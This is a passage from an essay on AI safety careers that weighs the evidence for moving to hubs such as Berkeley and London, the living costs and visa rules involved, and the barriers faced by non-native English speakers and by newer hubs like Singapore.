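| Boudreau and colleagues | Same room for 90 minutes | Another room that evening | Joint grant applications | Two guests who meet at a mixer and two who don't |
| Lin and colleagues | Same city | Different cities | Breakthrough papers and patents | A London team and a team split between London and Berkeley |

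Only the comparison of cities directly addresses where to live, and it is the weakest evidence of cause and effect. The better evidence concerns distances that people could walk in ten minutes. The retailer's engineers got no more help from a teammate in the next building than from one several states away. If AI safety works the same way, someone who moves to Berkeley but works alone in a rented room gets little of the benefit that these studies found. They would need a desk near people who know more than they do, which requires approval at Constellation or LISA.

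Living in a hub makes it practical to use such a desk every day, but a visitor with a desk for four weeks should learn more in that time than a resident without one. The engineers' experience also suggests that it matters who else is in the office. Having one distant teammate reduced the feedback among those who still sat together by 14.5%, apparently because the whole team moved its meetings online. A fellow who comes to London to work with a mentor in California might therefore gain less from the office than they expect, though they could still learn from the other fellows.

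Of the five ways a hub might help someone's career, the studies give good support for learning from colleagues and some support for meeting collaborators. They don't test whether locals hear of jobs earlier, get more trusted recommendations or find it easier to change employers. They also don't show that an employer would choose a local applicant over an equally good one from elsewhere. Everyone studied already had a job, a room in the building or a post at a university or company, whereas a newcomer's main problem is getting one of these.

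The engineering study applies best to AI safety, because new safety researchers also learn by having more experienced people criticise their experiments. It gives reason to expect a real benefit from an in-person fellowship, particularly for young people. However, the 18.3% it reports is an increase in comments, and nobody knows how much extra comments improve someone's chance of getting a job at an evaluations group.

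### A better test

The fellowships already have much of the information needed for a more direct test, which is to compare applicants who were barely accepted with those who were barely rejected. A small difference in a score or a mentor's mood decides who gets in near the cutoff, so the two groups should be almost equally good. If the accepted group does much better over the next two years, the fellowship is probably the reason.

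MATS would be a good place to compare applicants on either side of an admission cutoff. Each mentor has a separate cutoff, so a researcher would compare applicants to the same mentor. An organiser could use applications from 2024, for which two years of results would already be available.

The test would need several rounds of applicants. Suppose 40 mentors each supply one person from each side of the line per round, and 30% of the rejected applicants have an AI safety job two years later. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 45% among the accepted applicants, the researcher would need about 160 people in each group, or four rounds. Detecting an increase to 40% would take about 350 in each group, or nine rounds. Programmes could reach these numbers sooner by combining their data.

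A few precautions would make the answer much more trustworthy:

- Count a job anywhere as a success, including a remote one, so that the test doesn't favour people who moved.
- Look up everyone's public career history instead of relying on a survey, because rejected applicants have little reason to reply.
- Check that people on both sides of the line had similar publications and were equally likely to live in a hub already. If mentors had nudged their friends over the line, this check might reveal it.
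- Record who reapplied or joined another fellowship. If many rejected applicants went to Astra instead, the comparison would make MATS look less useful than it is.

This would measure the effect of the whole fellowship, including the stipend, the mentor and a well-known name on a résumé. To isolate the effect of place, a programme could ask accepted fellows whether they would accept either office or remote work, then draw lots to decide where those who said yes would work. Both groups would have the same mentors, stipend and programme name. MATS's extension is well suited to such a trial because it already allows both arrangements. About 170 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference between 45% and 60% finding jobs.

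Some fellows would object to having a lottery decide where they spend six months, and those who agreed to it would mostly be people who could move fairly easily. The result would be a good guide for a recent graduate choosing between Toronto and Berkeley, but a weaker one for a parent in Denver who may only be able to do a fellowship remotely.

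## The cost of moving, visas and the programmes that pay

A trial that randomly assigned fellows to Berkeley, London or home would leave out anyone who couldn't get a visa. Someone who goes to a hub without a fellowship or a job has to pay for everything themselves, and a foreigner in that position usually can't stay for a year even with enough savings.

### Three months and a first year

The budget below is for a single person who rents a private room and a shared desk. The Berkeley rent is $1,700 a month, the middle of the range that ES and Vaidehi gave for 2022. The London rent is assumed to be £1,000 a month for a room in a shared flat. The desk prices are for the cheapest monthly memberships at Mox, across the bay in San Francisco, and at LISA. The last line assumes $1,000 a month in Berkeley and £600 in London.

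| | Berkeley, three months | Berkeley, one year | London, three months | London, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | $5,100 | $20,400 | £3,000 | £12,000 |
| Desk | $1,350 | $5,400 | £1,350 | £5,400 |
| Food, transport and the rest | $3,000 | $12,000 | £1,800 | £7,200 |
| Total | $9,450 | $37,800 | £6,150 | £24,600 |

These figures exclude flights, a deposit on the room and health insurance, which alone can cost several hundred dollars a month in the United States. The Berkeley rent figure is four years old. If rents have risen by 20% since then, a stay there would cost about $1,000 more for three months and $4,100 more for a year. At $1.30 to the pound, London is about 15% cheaper than Berkeley, but slightly different assumptions would remove the gap.

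A frugal person could cut the cost of three months in Berkeley to about $6,200 by sharing a bedroom and not renting a desk. But a newcomer who works alone at home loses most of the benefits that the studies of proximity found, so going without a desk is a poor way to save money. A free visit to FAR.Labs would provide a desk for up to four weeks.

For someone who quits a job to go, lost pay probably matters more than rent. A person earning $60,000 a year gives up $15,000 before tax over three months, which is more than the whole Berkeley budget. Someone who keeps renting a flat at home pays two rents.

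If matthes is right about how soon the benefits of living in a hub diminish, a three-month stay provides most of them for a quarter of the cost of a year. The Transformative AI Fund's smallest typical grant, $10,000, would just about cover such a stay in Berkeley, excluding flights. GovAI pays its fellows in London £12,000 for 12 weeks, almost twice the London budget. A newcomer with $10,000 in savings therefore has good reason to apply for grants and fellowships before spending it.

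### Visiting the United States

Citizens of certain countries can visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visitor visa, according to Thomas Jefferson University's *Department's Guide to Visa Sponsorship*. Others need a B-1 visa for business or a B-2 for tourism. Ninety days is enough for the three-month stay in the budget. A visitor can go to talks, meet researchers and have lunch at Constellation as a guest.

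American rules let business visitors do independent research, but not work for an American employer. A researcher paid by a university in Warsaw could reasonably spend two months doing independent research in Berkeley. It is less clear whether someone living on a grant from an American foundation could do the same, so they should ask a lawyer before travelling.

### The J-1 and the O-1

The J-1 is a visa for exchange visitors on a particular programme with an approved sponsor. MATS provides J-1 visas to foreign fellows in Berkeley and describes its stipend as a private grant for independent research, so the J-1 does allow independent research on a grant, but only within a programme like this one. Fellows on a J-1 have to take part full time. MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates with other commitments work 20 hours a week, but those who would need a J-1 can do so only remotely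 or from Britain.

Some J-1 holders must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B, the usual visa for a skilled job. Whether this applies depends on the person's country, field and source of funding. Someone who hopes to stay in Berkeley should find out before accepting the J-1, because the requirement could delay a job there.

The O-1 visa is for people with extraordinary ability in science and some other fields. It has no annual limit and can last up to three years at first. Applicants typically show prizes, influential publications, work as a reviewer or unusually high pay, and few people looking for their first AI safety job have such a record. An American employer or agent has to file the petition. An agent can sometimes file for a person with several sources of work, so a well-known independent researcher might be able to live on grants with an O-1.

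### The H-1B and its disputed fee

The H-1B visa requires an employer, so nobody can use it to live in the US on a research grant. Employers enter candidates in an annual lottery, as Mondaq's *USCIS Clarifies When $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Required* explains. There are 65,000 visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American institutions. A visa generally lasts up to three years, and the employer can extend it to six.

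Employers register candidates for the H-1B visa lottery in March, for jobs that start in October. The next MATS cohort finishes on 10 April 2027, so a fellow who gets an offer from Anthropic that month will have missed the 2027 lottery. Anthropic could register them in March 2028 and, if they were selected, they could start that October, 18 months after the fellowship ended. Anthropic might let them begin in London instead.

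In September 2025, President Trump added a $100,000 fee for certain new H-1B workers coming from abroad. Only 85 employers had paid it by mid-February 2026, according to a government court filing cited in Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*. A federal judge in Boston blocked the fee in June, and an appeals court refused in July to restore it. *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that a second judge, in Oakland, also ruled against it on 30 September. Trump had extended the fee to September 2027, but as of 1 October the government wasn't collecting it.

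A higher court could still bring the fee back, and the government has proposed a permanent replacement. *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026), from USCIS, the American immigration service, puts the proposed fee at $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. The fee would apply even to people with advanced degrees from American universities. A company would therefore pay the same fee to hire a foreign student finishing a doctorate at Berkeley as to hire someone in Bangalore.

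The proposal would affect AI safety employers very differently. McKenzie (2026) reported that universities and nonprofit research organisations would not have to pay. They can generally also hire H-1B workers at any time of year, outside the lottery. Redwood Research and METR are research nonprofits, so they may well qualify, though each would have to show that it meets the legal definition. That would be harder for an advocacy group or a nonprofit that mainly runs events.

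OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay the fee but could afford it. Spread over three years, it comes to about $34,400 a year, which would add 12% to the lowest salary OpenAI offered its interpretability researcher and 25% to a salary of $136,000. A small safety company might decide that a foreign junior researcher wasn't worth the extra cost. The fee would make foreign newcomers more dependent on the nonprofits and the richest companies.

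### Nationality bans

For some applicants, citizenship matters more than money or ability. The United States fully or partly bars citizens of 39 countries, as well as people travelling on Palestinian Authority documents. The ban was still in effect on 1 September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. In August, a judge struck down a separate pause on permanent immigration from 75 countries, but that decision didn't affect the travel ban.

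Nineteen countries face a full ban, including Iran, Syria, Sudan and Myanmar. Their citizens can't get any of the visas described above unless an exception applies. Columbia University's *Presidential Proclamation Expands List of Countries Subject to Travel Bans* lists another 19 under a partial ban, including Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Venezuela and Cuba. The partial ban stops their citizens from entering on visitor, student and J visas. One more country, Turkmenistan, now faces a ban only on permanent immigration.

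The partial ban doesn't cover the H-1B or the O-1 but shortens how long they remain valid, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Expands Travel Ban to 36 Countries*. A Nigerian researcher can therefore come to Berkeley for a job, but not for the fellowship that might have led to one. The ban doesn't apply to people who already had a valid visa or were in the United States when it began on 1 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded “Travel Ban” to Take Effect January 1, 2026*.

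The 39 countries include 26 in Africa, almost half of the continent's total. Africans new to AI safety already have few local groups to join, and the ban now blocks many of them from most routes to a stay in California.

### Working in Britain

Britain's main work visa, the Skilled Worker visa, requires a job offer from an employer with a sponsor licence. The licence fee for a charity is £611, according to the government's *Skilled Worker visa*, so a small nonprofit could reasonably apply for one to hire a single good candidate. NHS Employers' *Skilled Worker Route* gives £41,700 as the usual minimum salary for new applicants, though some people qualify with £33,400. The London salaries at 80,000 Hours are at least double the usual minimum, but a junior research assistant might earn too little to qualify.

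Applicants for the UK's Skilled Worker visa pay its fee and a health surcharge of £1,035 per year of stay, all in advance, unless the employer covers these costs. *Skilled Worker Visa Fees & Sponsor Costs 2026* (Morris) puts the visa fee at £819 to £1,865. At the lower fee, a three-year visa costs the worker £3,924, or almost four months' rent in the London budget. The employer separately pays a skills charge of up to £1,320 a year. A person with a grant but no employer can't use this visa.

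The Global Talent visa suits independent researchers much better, and one of several routes to it is for people named in a research grant. They need an award letter and a guarantee from their host institution, and both the funder and the host must be on official lists, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global talent*. Funders added since 2020 include the Getty Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation (*UKRI endorsement*, 2020). A researcher with money from Coefficient Giving and a desk at LISA can use this route only if both are listed. Anyone can nominate a missing organisation, according to UKRI's *Getting a Global Talent visa to do research in the UK*, but that could take longer than the grant lasts.

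Researchers can avoid the lists by submitting their record for peer review. The Royal Academy of Engineering confirms that this route doesn't tie them to particular host organisations. A separate route for leaders in digital technology explicitly includes AI. Its holders can be employees, self-employed or company directors, and can change jobs without telling the government, according to *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology*. They can stay for up to five years at a time and bring eligible family members, and they need no minimum salary. People with less than five years in technology can apply as potential leaders if they can show exceptional promise.

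This is probably the best visa in either country for someone who wants to live near a hub on a grant. It would let a researcher move to London, work from LISA for a year and then join Apollo Research without a new visa. But like the O-1, it is easiest to get for people who already have a record, and a newcomer who has finished one online course is unlikely to persuade the assessors.

| Visa | What the applicant needs | Independent research on a grant? |
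|---|---|---|
| J-1 (US) | A place on a sponsored programme | Yes, within the programme |
| H-1B (US) | An employer and, usually, luck in the lottery | No |
| O-1 (US) | An outstanding record and an American petitioner | Sometimes, through an agent |
| Skilled Worker (UK) | A job with a licensed employer | No |
| Global Talent (UK), grant route | A listed funder and a listed host | Yes |
| Global Talent (UK), peer review or digital technology | A strong record or exceptional promise | Yes |

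### Two applicants to MATS

Suppose MATS accepts two equally good researchers for the programme starting on 19 January 2027. One has only an Indian passport, the other only a Nigerian one, and both live in their home countries. MATS sends offers in early to mid-November, so they have about ten weeks to arrange their travel.

The Indian researcher can ask MATS for a J-1 visa. If the consulate issues it in time, they spend 12 weeks in Berkeley with free housing and meet people who may later hire them. An employer that wants them in California afterwards still has to go through the H-1B process.

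The Nigerian researcher can't enter the United States on a J-1. MATS says it can probably offer a place in its London office to someone who has trouble getting a visa for Berkeley, but it provides no visa support for London. The researcher can't use a MATS stipend to get a Skilled Worker visa, because it isn't a job with a licensed employer. They could try for a Global Talent visa, but ten weeks is very little time to gather evidence, win an endorsement and get the visa. Unless they had started months earlier, they would probably have to ask the mentor for a remote place and work from Lagos.

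The London office is therefore a good fallback for people who already have the right to be there, such as a Nigerian with a British work visa that allows the fellowship. It does little for a Nigerian still in Nigeria, who might do better to apply to GovAI. GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa for its London fellows, though applicants are far less likely to get in than at MATS. MATS would help applicants in the banned countries more by finding a way to sponsor visas in London than by raising its stipend.

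### The Visiting Fellowship

Constellation's Visiting Fellowship pays most of the cost of a three- to six-month stay in Berkeley. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, it covers travel, housing, a desk, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. In the budget above, the room and desk alone would cost $6,450 for three months or $12,900 for six. Fellows can come for up to six months in any two-year period. They can't take part remotely, and Constellation expects them in the office about three days a week.

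The fellowship pays no stipend, because applicants should already be working full time on AI safety or something close to it. The typical fellow has a salary or a grant and does the same work from Berkeley for a while. If money is an obstacle, Constellation may arrange a paid residency or help the applicant find funding. People unsure whether they fit can still apply, but a software engineer who hopes to enter the field would do better with MATS or Astra.

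Constellation offers guidance on visas but, unlike MATS, doesn't promise a J-1. A researcher with a foreign salary might be able to come as a business visitor, though a citizen of a visa-waiver country would have to leave after 90 days, at the low end of the range.

Dozens of people from Constellation's programmes have gone on to safety jobs at organisations such as METR, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes. This count means little for visiting fellows, because they already worked in the field before they came. A more useful measure would be how many of them changed employer or found a new collaborator, as Alex Mallen did at Redwood Research, and how many would have done so from home.

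### Blackpool and the Bahamas

CEEALAR, originally called the EA Hotel, gives people in and around EA a cheap place to work or study. It opened in 2018 in a former hotel in Blackpool, a seaside town in north-west England. The *Opportunities Board* listed its Grantee Residency in 2026. CEEALAR has been more open to people without an established career than Constellation's Visiting Fellowship is.

Blackpool is about three hours from London by train, so a resident can't easily go to an evening talk at LISA. The residence offers time and the company of other residents. Someone who would need £24,600 for a year in London could spend the year learning to run experiments with few living costs, and take the train south for conferences. matthes makes the same argument for cheap cities, but the residence also provides housemates. Living there makes most sense for someone who needs six months of study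 before an employer would be interested, and least for someone who already has the skills and needs introductions.

There seems to be no independent count of how many residents later found AI safety jobs. Because of the selection effect, the fairest comparison would be between residents and applicants CEEALAR wanted to accept but had no room for.

In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX tried to create a hub almost from nothing in the Bahamas, where it had its headquarters. It brought people from the EA movement to the islands and paid for housing and office space. The guests were mostly people who could leave home for months and whose work EA funders already valued. The stay cost them very little and put them near one of the movement's richest donors.

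FTX collapsed that November, and the hub closed. Nobody seems to have traced where the guests worked afterwards, so it is unknown whether a few months there helped their careers. They could go home to other jobs and funders, while anyone who had moved permanently for FTX's money would have lost their reason for being there. When the Lightcone Offices closed a few months later, their members could look for desks elsewhere in Berkeley, but the Bahamas had no other funder like FTX.

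### What earlier movers wanted

Before the pandemic, many AI researchers were willing to move to the United States or Britain. In September and October 2019, *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people with papers at two leading AI conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 responded. Among those living outside the United States, 58% saw at least about a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. The equivalent figures were 35% for Britain, 28% for Canada, 25% for Switzerland and 16% for France.

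Professional opportunities mattered to 91% of respondents when they thought about moving, and just under half cited ease of immigration. Researchers move for work and put up with a good deal of paperwork to do it, so a new hub with simple visas but no employers would probably attract few of them. Zwetsloot and colleagues also describe a survey of people with AI doctorates who had left the United States. A third called the immigration system highly relevant to their decision, but 58% cited jobs abroad and 57% cited family and friends.

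In the 2019 survey, 69% of respondents living in the United States thought visa problems seriously hindered AI research there. The figures for Britain and Canada were 44% and 29%. The survey predates the H-1B fee and the current travel ban, so respondents in the United States would probably be at least as concerned today.

The survey covered accomplished researchers from across AI. Someone with a paper at a top conference can hope for an O-1 or a Global Talent visa, but most newcomers to AI safety can't. Respondents could also say that a move was possible without committing to one, so the 58% measures how attractive the United States was to them, and far fewer will have moved there.

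CFAR, the rationality training group, asked workshop participants about moves they had made. In its 2017 impact report, as quoted on LessWrong, 29% of the participants whose expected impact had risen said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the rest. But if CFAR treated a move to Berkeley as a sign of greater impact, part of the gap follows from how it defined impact.

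The same LessWrong page includes less happy reports. One describes a winter gathering where the theme turned out to be people arriving in the Bay Area "running on a dream and a promise of community". Many of these newcomers were lonely, and they found everyone trying to get time with a tiny number of well-connected people.

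## Researchers whose first language is not English

A newcomer at a gathering may get five minutes to explain their work to the few people everyone wants to talk to, and has to do it in English. Someone who grew up speaking English will usually find this easier than someone who learned it at school, even if their ideas are equally good.

It is easy to confuse the effects of language and distance, because many people who live far from Berkeley and London also speak English as a second language. Imagine four equally able researchers with the same savings. Two grew up speaking English and live in London and Auckland. The other two grew up speaking Portuguese and live in London and Goiânia, Brazil. Comparing the success of the two Londoners would show the effect of language, and comparing the two native English speakers would show the effect of distance. Moving to London might help the researcher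 from Goiânia more than the one from Auckland because it would also improve their English, or less if they couldn't follow conversations at lunch.

Nobody seems to have made these comparisons for AI safety jobs, mentors or grants. The best evidence on language comes from other sciences.

### Extra work and rejections

*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities between June and October 2021. The native English speakers were British or Nigerian. The others came from countries where average English proficiency is moderate (Spain, Bolivia and Ukraine) or lower (Japan, Bangladesh and Nepal). Most figures in the table are for people who had published one paper in English.

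| | Native speakers | Moderate-English countries | Weaker-English countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read a paper | – | 47% more | 91% more |
| Time to write a first draft | – | 51% more | 30% more |
| Time to prepare a talk | – | 94% more | 38% more |
| Had a paper rejected because of its English | 14% | 38% | 36% |
| Often told to improve the English when revising | 3% | 43% | 43% |

The non-native speakers estimated that they would read the same paper in their own language faster than native speakers read it in English, so ability doesn't explain why they read more slowly in English. A doctoral student could spend up to 19 extra working days a year on reading. If an AI safety course sets three hours of reading a week, mostly long forum posts and papers, someone who reads at the slowest of these rates needs almost six hours.

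Language also kept some researchers away from events where they might have met collaborators. Among early-career researchers from Japan and Spain, about 30% often or always skipped conferences held in English because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks.

These figures probably understate the problem, because everyone surveyed had already published in English and those who had given up were not included. But the rejection figures may not apply to AI safety. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that before language models became common, easy-to-read papers had only a slight advantage at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

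A second paper from the same survey comes closest to comparing the two Portuguese speakers. In *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) found that non-native speakers who had lived longer in English-speaking countries had published more papers in English. Better English could explain this, but so could better access to collaborators, as they acknowledge. More productive researchers may also have been more likely to get jobs abroad.

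### What AI writing tools have changed

The survey ended about a year before ChatGPT came out. Since then, the use of AI writing tools has grown faster among researchers in non-English-speaking countries than among those in English-speaking ones. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, analysed more than two million biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose from 4% to 19% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 6% to 17% in papers from English-speaking ones. The gap in output between the two groups of countries was smaller among scientists who had increased their use of AI the most, though the effect was modest.

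*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found larger gains. It compared how many preprints researchers posted before and after their abstracts first showed signs of AI use. Output rose by 43–89%, depending on the archive, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24–46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a poor guide to first language, and some of the increase may be because people start using AI when they have more to write up. The study also left out papers on core AI topics, which would include much technical safety research.

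Researchers with Asian names who worked in English-speaking countries also gained, and their gains differed reliably from those of researchers in Asia in only one of the three archives. AI tools may therefore help a Portuguese speaker in London about as much as one in Goiânia. According to *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025), non-native speakers used to overcome their disadvantage partly by spending time in English-speaking research environments or paying editors. They have one less reason to move now that a cheap AI model can edit a paper.

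More papers don't necessarily bring more recognition. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 230,000 articles, which found that authors from the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and much of Asia) adopted AI writing tools more readily, but Western authors were still cited more. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse one in AI-assisted papers. They worry that if good writing no longer helps assessors pick out good work, assessors may rely more on famous names and institutions. That would favour an applicant with a reference from Constellation over one in Goiânia with a well-written proposal.

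AI models also help fluent users slightly more. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open models the same requests in English at different levels of fluency. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but vague or badly organised requests got worse answers. Improving one aspect of a request by one point out of four raised the quality of the answer by 0.04–0.14 points out of five. A Portuguese speaker might avoid some of this disadvantage by writing the request in Portuguese.

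The evidence for the four researchers is very uneven.

| Researcher | Barriers | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| English speaker in London | Neither | The comparison group in the science studies |
| English speaker in Auckland | Distance | Personal accounts, such as that of the EA who moved home to Melbourne |
| Portuguese speaker in London | Language | Amano and colleagues on years spent abroad; Kusumegi and colleagues on gains from AI |
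| Portuguese speaker in Goiânia | Both | Amano and colleagues on time and rejections; Liu and colleagues on AI use |

### Written applications

Researchers who use AI to help write their papers may have to apply for fellowships without it. MATS forbids applicants to use language models for any part of the application unless a form or work test explicitly allows it. It monitors for AI use and may disqualify applicants who break this rule. MATS has good reason to want to know how applicants think, but writing without AI is a much greater disadvantage for a native Portuguese speaker in Goiânia than for a native English speaker in Auckland.

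Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to write a first draft themselves and then refine it with Claude. Two months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that Anthropic allowed no AI in applications because the company wanted to judge how people communicated without AI. MATS could adopt Anthropic's newer, less strict rule for its written questions and still keep AI out of its tests of research skill.

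Monitoring may also harm people who obey the rule. *AI in transplantation*, an article on AI in medical publishing, cites research in which AI detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of texts by non-native speakers as AI-written, and almost none by native speakers. Those were older detectors, and MATS doesn't explain how it checks, so the risk to an honest applicant today is unknown.

The language model that scores MATS applications might also be biased. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 504 machine learning papers in styles typical of native or non-native writers, and in confident or hesitant styles, then used six language models to review them. Native-like style made only a small difference, which varied by model, but confident phrasing consistently improved the reviews. An applicant may therefore lose more by repeatedly writing "it appears that"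 than by using a slightly odd idiom. However, the non-native versions contained no grammatical mistakes, and a model scoring real applications might penalise such mistakes.

### Interviews, lunch and references

Live interviews are probably harder for non-native speakers than written applications. Anthropic generally bans AI during live interviews because it wants to see how candidates "think through problems in real time". Candidates can face up to five rounds of interviews and tests, including a "culture interview" about values and ethical dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*. A candidate can write a correct program in a coding test even if they explain it badly, but in a conversation about ethics they can show their thinking only through what they say, and must work out their views while searching for the English to express them.

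According to *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* (Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich, 2026), employers often rate people with a foreign accent less favourably than native speakers, partly because they find them harder to understand. Getting to know the interviewer might help. In *Familiarity Determines Whether Accent Affects Attitudes and Behaviors of the Listener*, an experiment on Mandarin accents, the effect of an accent on hiring decisions depended on whether the listener knew the speaker. The experiment had only 26 participants, all students, so it is weak evidence that living near employers might reduce the penalty.

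Researchers who work in London may still not take a full part in conversations there if English isn't their first language. The French co-director of EA Switzerland wrote in *The privilege of native English speakers* that non-native speakers avoid asking people to slow down or repeat themselves, because it can make them look incompetent. They may also stay silent in meetings for the same reason, according to *English as a dominant language in the movement*. If so, they hear about fewer job openings over lunch than native speakers in the same office, and their colleagues have less to say when asked to recommend them.

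One reader of the co-director's post replied that communicating in English is among the most important skills for most professional EA jobs, so native speakers will naturally hold more of them, just as tall people dominate basketball. Another doubted that EA jobs require better English than academia or technology start-ups, which they thought had a wider mix of native languages. The first reader's argument is fairly strong for a fundraiser or a policy adviser in Washington, but weak for an interpretability researcher, because colleagues can read the researcher's code.

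With references, distance is a bigger problem than language. The co-director had heard that an assessor found one Swiss project hard to judge because they didn't know how selective it was, whereas they had a much better sense of this for American projects. A professor in Auckland writes perfect English but may be as unknown in Berkeley as one in Goiânia. MATS sends referees its own questions, so they don't need to know how to write an American-style letter, but it still has to decide how much to trust praise from someone it doesn't know.

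### Courses and groups in other languages

Newcomers can now learn the basics of AI safety in Spanish. Carreras con Impacto, a Latin American careers programme on catastrophic risks, received 1,449 applications for its online courses and accepted 351. It then chose ten projects for 14 weeks of mentoring, three of them on AI. Two alumni co-founded a Colombian AI safety group, and one of them also got into ML4Good, an AI safety training programme. The *ENAIS AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter Spanish edition* offered an online introductory course in February and March. *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (Abriola, 2024) sets out a mostly theoretical course at the University of Buenos Aires, with a syllabus in Spanish.

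Students soon need English once they move beyond introductory material. *Starting a Spanish language AI safety newsletter* (2026) says that many of the field's basic texts have no official Spanish translation. Students in Mérida, Mexico, felt overwhelmed as they worked through ARENA's materials, so they wrote *AI safety guide for true beginners by true begginers* in Spanish. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) asks participants in its in-person course to have "a good level of English".

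BAISH has a couple of hundred members, and its sister project AISAR pays advanced students $600 a month for six months of part-time research, but few local jobs follow. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, by a Brazilian who has worked at Oxford, found no university lab in the region devoted to technical alignment. Two of the best-known training programmes, Condor Camp and a fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. The author concludes that the route into the field still mostly "feeds people outward". In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Gelves (2026) reports that 14 of 16 survey respondents were trying to move into AI safety work. Unless Colombia gains AI safety employers, most of those who succeed will have to work remotely or leave.

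Portuguese speakers have one promising local option at the Federal University of Goiás, where researchers built MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese of whether AI models refuse harmful requests aimed at different minority groups. They found that a model's refusal rate can change sharply depending on the group targeted. Safeguards often work worse in languages other than English, so the Portuguese speaker in Goiânia is better qualified for this kind of research than either of the English speakers. Spanish has no equivalent on the same scale.

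Japan has more institutions. AI Safety Tokyo runs a study group in English and the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) runs one in Japanese, according to AI Safety Tokyo's invitation, *勉強会しませんか*. A commenter on *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?*, who wrote in English using the translation service DeepL, listed ALIGN alongside a government AI safety institute and an industry association. A Japanese researcher could plausibly build a career among these organisations without moving to London. But in slides introducing ALIGN, Takahashi (2024) described only a minor Japanese presence in alignment research, and nobody seems to have counted how many local jobs have resulted. Careers in Chinese may be even harder for outsiders to see, since the 2025 estimate of the field's size reportedly left out Chinese groups.

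### Language, income and nationality

Few people in effective altruism, the movement that supplies much of the AI safety field's staff, come from poorer countries. The survey team told a reader of *EA Survey 2024* that low- and middle-income countries made up about 7% of the sample, and that Brazil, India, China and the Philippines accounted for about half of that.

The 7% figure is a poor measure of how many respondents are non-native speakers. About 32% live in Europe outside the UK, mostly in rich countries where English is a second language, while many educated Indians and Filipinos have used English since school. The figure may also miss some people born in poorer countries. About a third of respondents in the UK and an eighth of those in the United States came from another country, and if the figure counts people by where they live, it leaves out a Brazilian in London, for example.

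Amano and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects of language and income separately. They could do this because their survey included Nigerians, who mostly speak English but come from a poorer country, and Japanese and Spanish scientists, who come from richer ones. At an average level of experience, scientists from countries with weaker English had published about a third fewer papers in English than native speakers, and scientists from poorer countries about a quarter fewer than those from richer ones. When papers in other languages were also counted, the language gap disappeared, and scientists from poorer countries had published more than those from richer ones. An employer in Berkeley who counts only English papers would underrate both groups.

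Researchers who struggle with English need different help from those who lack money or a visa. A Nigerian who grew up speaking English may do well in a MATS interview but have no money for a stay in London and no visa for Berkeley. A Japanese researcher with savings can visit either city, but might gain more from a few practice interviews in English than from a larger stipend.

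## New hubs since 2022

Since 2022, organisers in several cities have opened offices and started fellowships so that newcomers don't have to go to Berkeley or London for them. Five things that the established hubs offer are fairly easy to look for in a new one:

- permanent employers that can hire someone after a fellowship
- mentors who live in the city
- funders who live there or visit often
- a shared office that accepts individuals
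- people who stay after a programme ends

Berkeley and London have all five. Employers probably matter most, because experienced researchers tend to live where they work, and a fellow who can't find a job usually has to leave. An office is the easiest to provide, since it takes only a lease and money for the rent.

This section compares Singapore, Cape Town, Toronto and Boston. Boston replaces Paris, which mariushobbhahn and colleagues suggested in 2022 mainly for its influence on European politics. There seems to be little public information about how many AI safety staff work in Paris or what happens to newcomers who train there.

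### Singapore

Singapore has the strongest government support of the four. The national AI safety institute works with the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which has a $50 million grant for research on trustworthy technology, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*. The grant covers more than AI safety. Teo (2026) explained in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* that the government is interested in this research because Singapore can't outspend the biggest AI investors and hopes to attract AI work by being a place where people trust the technology.

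The Singapore AI Safety Hub is a separate organisation that has a shared office and runs events. Its founder, Miro Plueckebaum, was its managing director in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Miro Plueckebaum*. According to the hub's invitation, 112 people attended its launch party, and the speakers included members who worked for FAR.AI, Apart Research, Truthful AI and The Future Society.

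In July 2026 FAR.AI opened an office in Singapore, its first outside the United States. Supporters of new hubs hope for this sequence, in which a remote worker takes a desk in a shared office and the employer later opens an office nearby. But *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) stresses relationships with two government agencies and the National University of Singapore, so FAR.AI might have opened the office anyway. FAR.AI didn't say how many people would work there.

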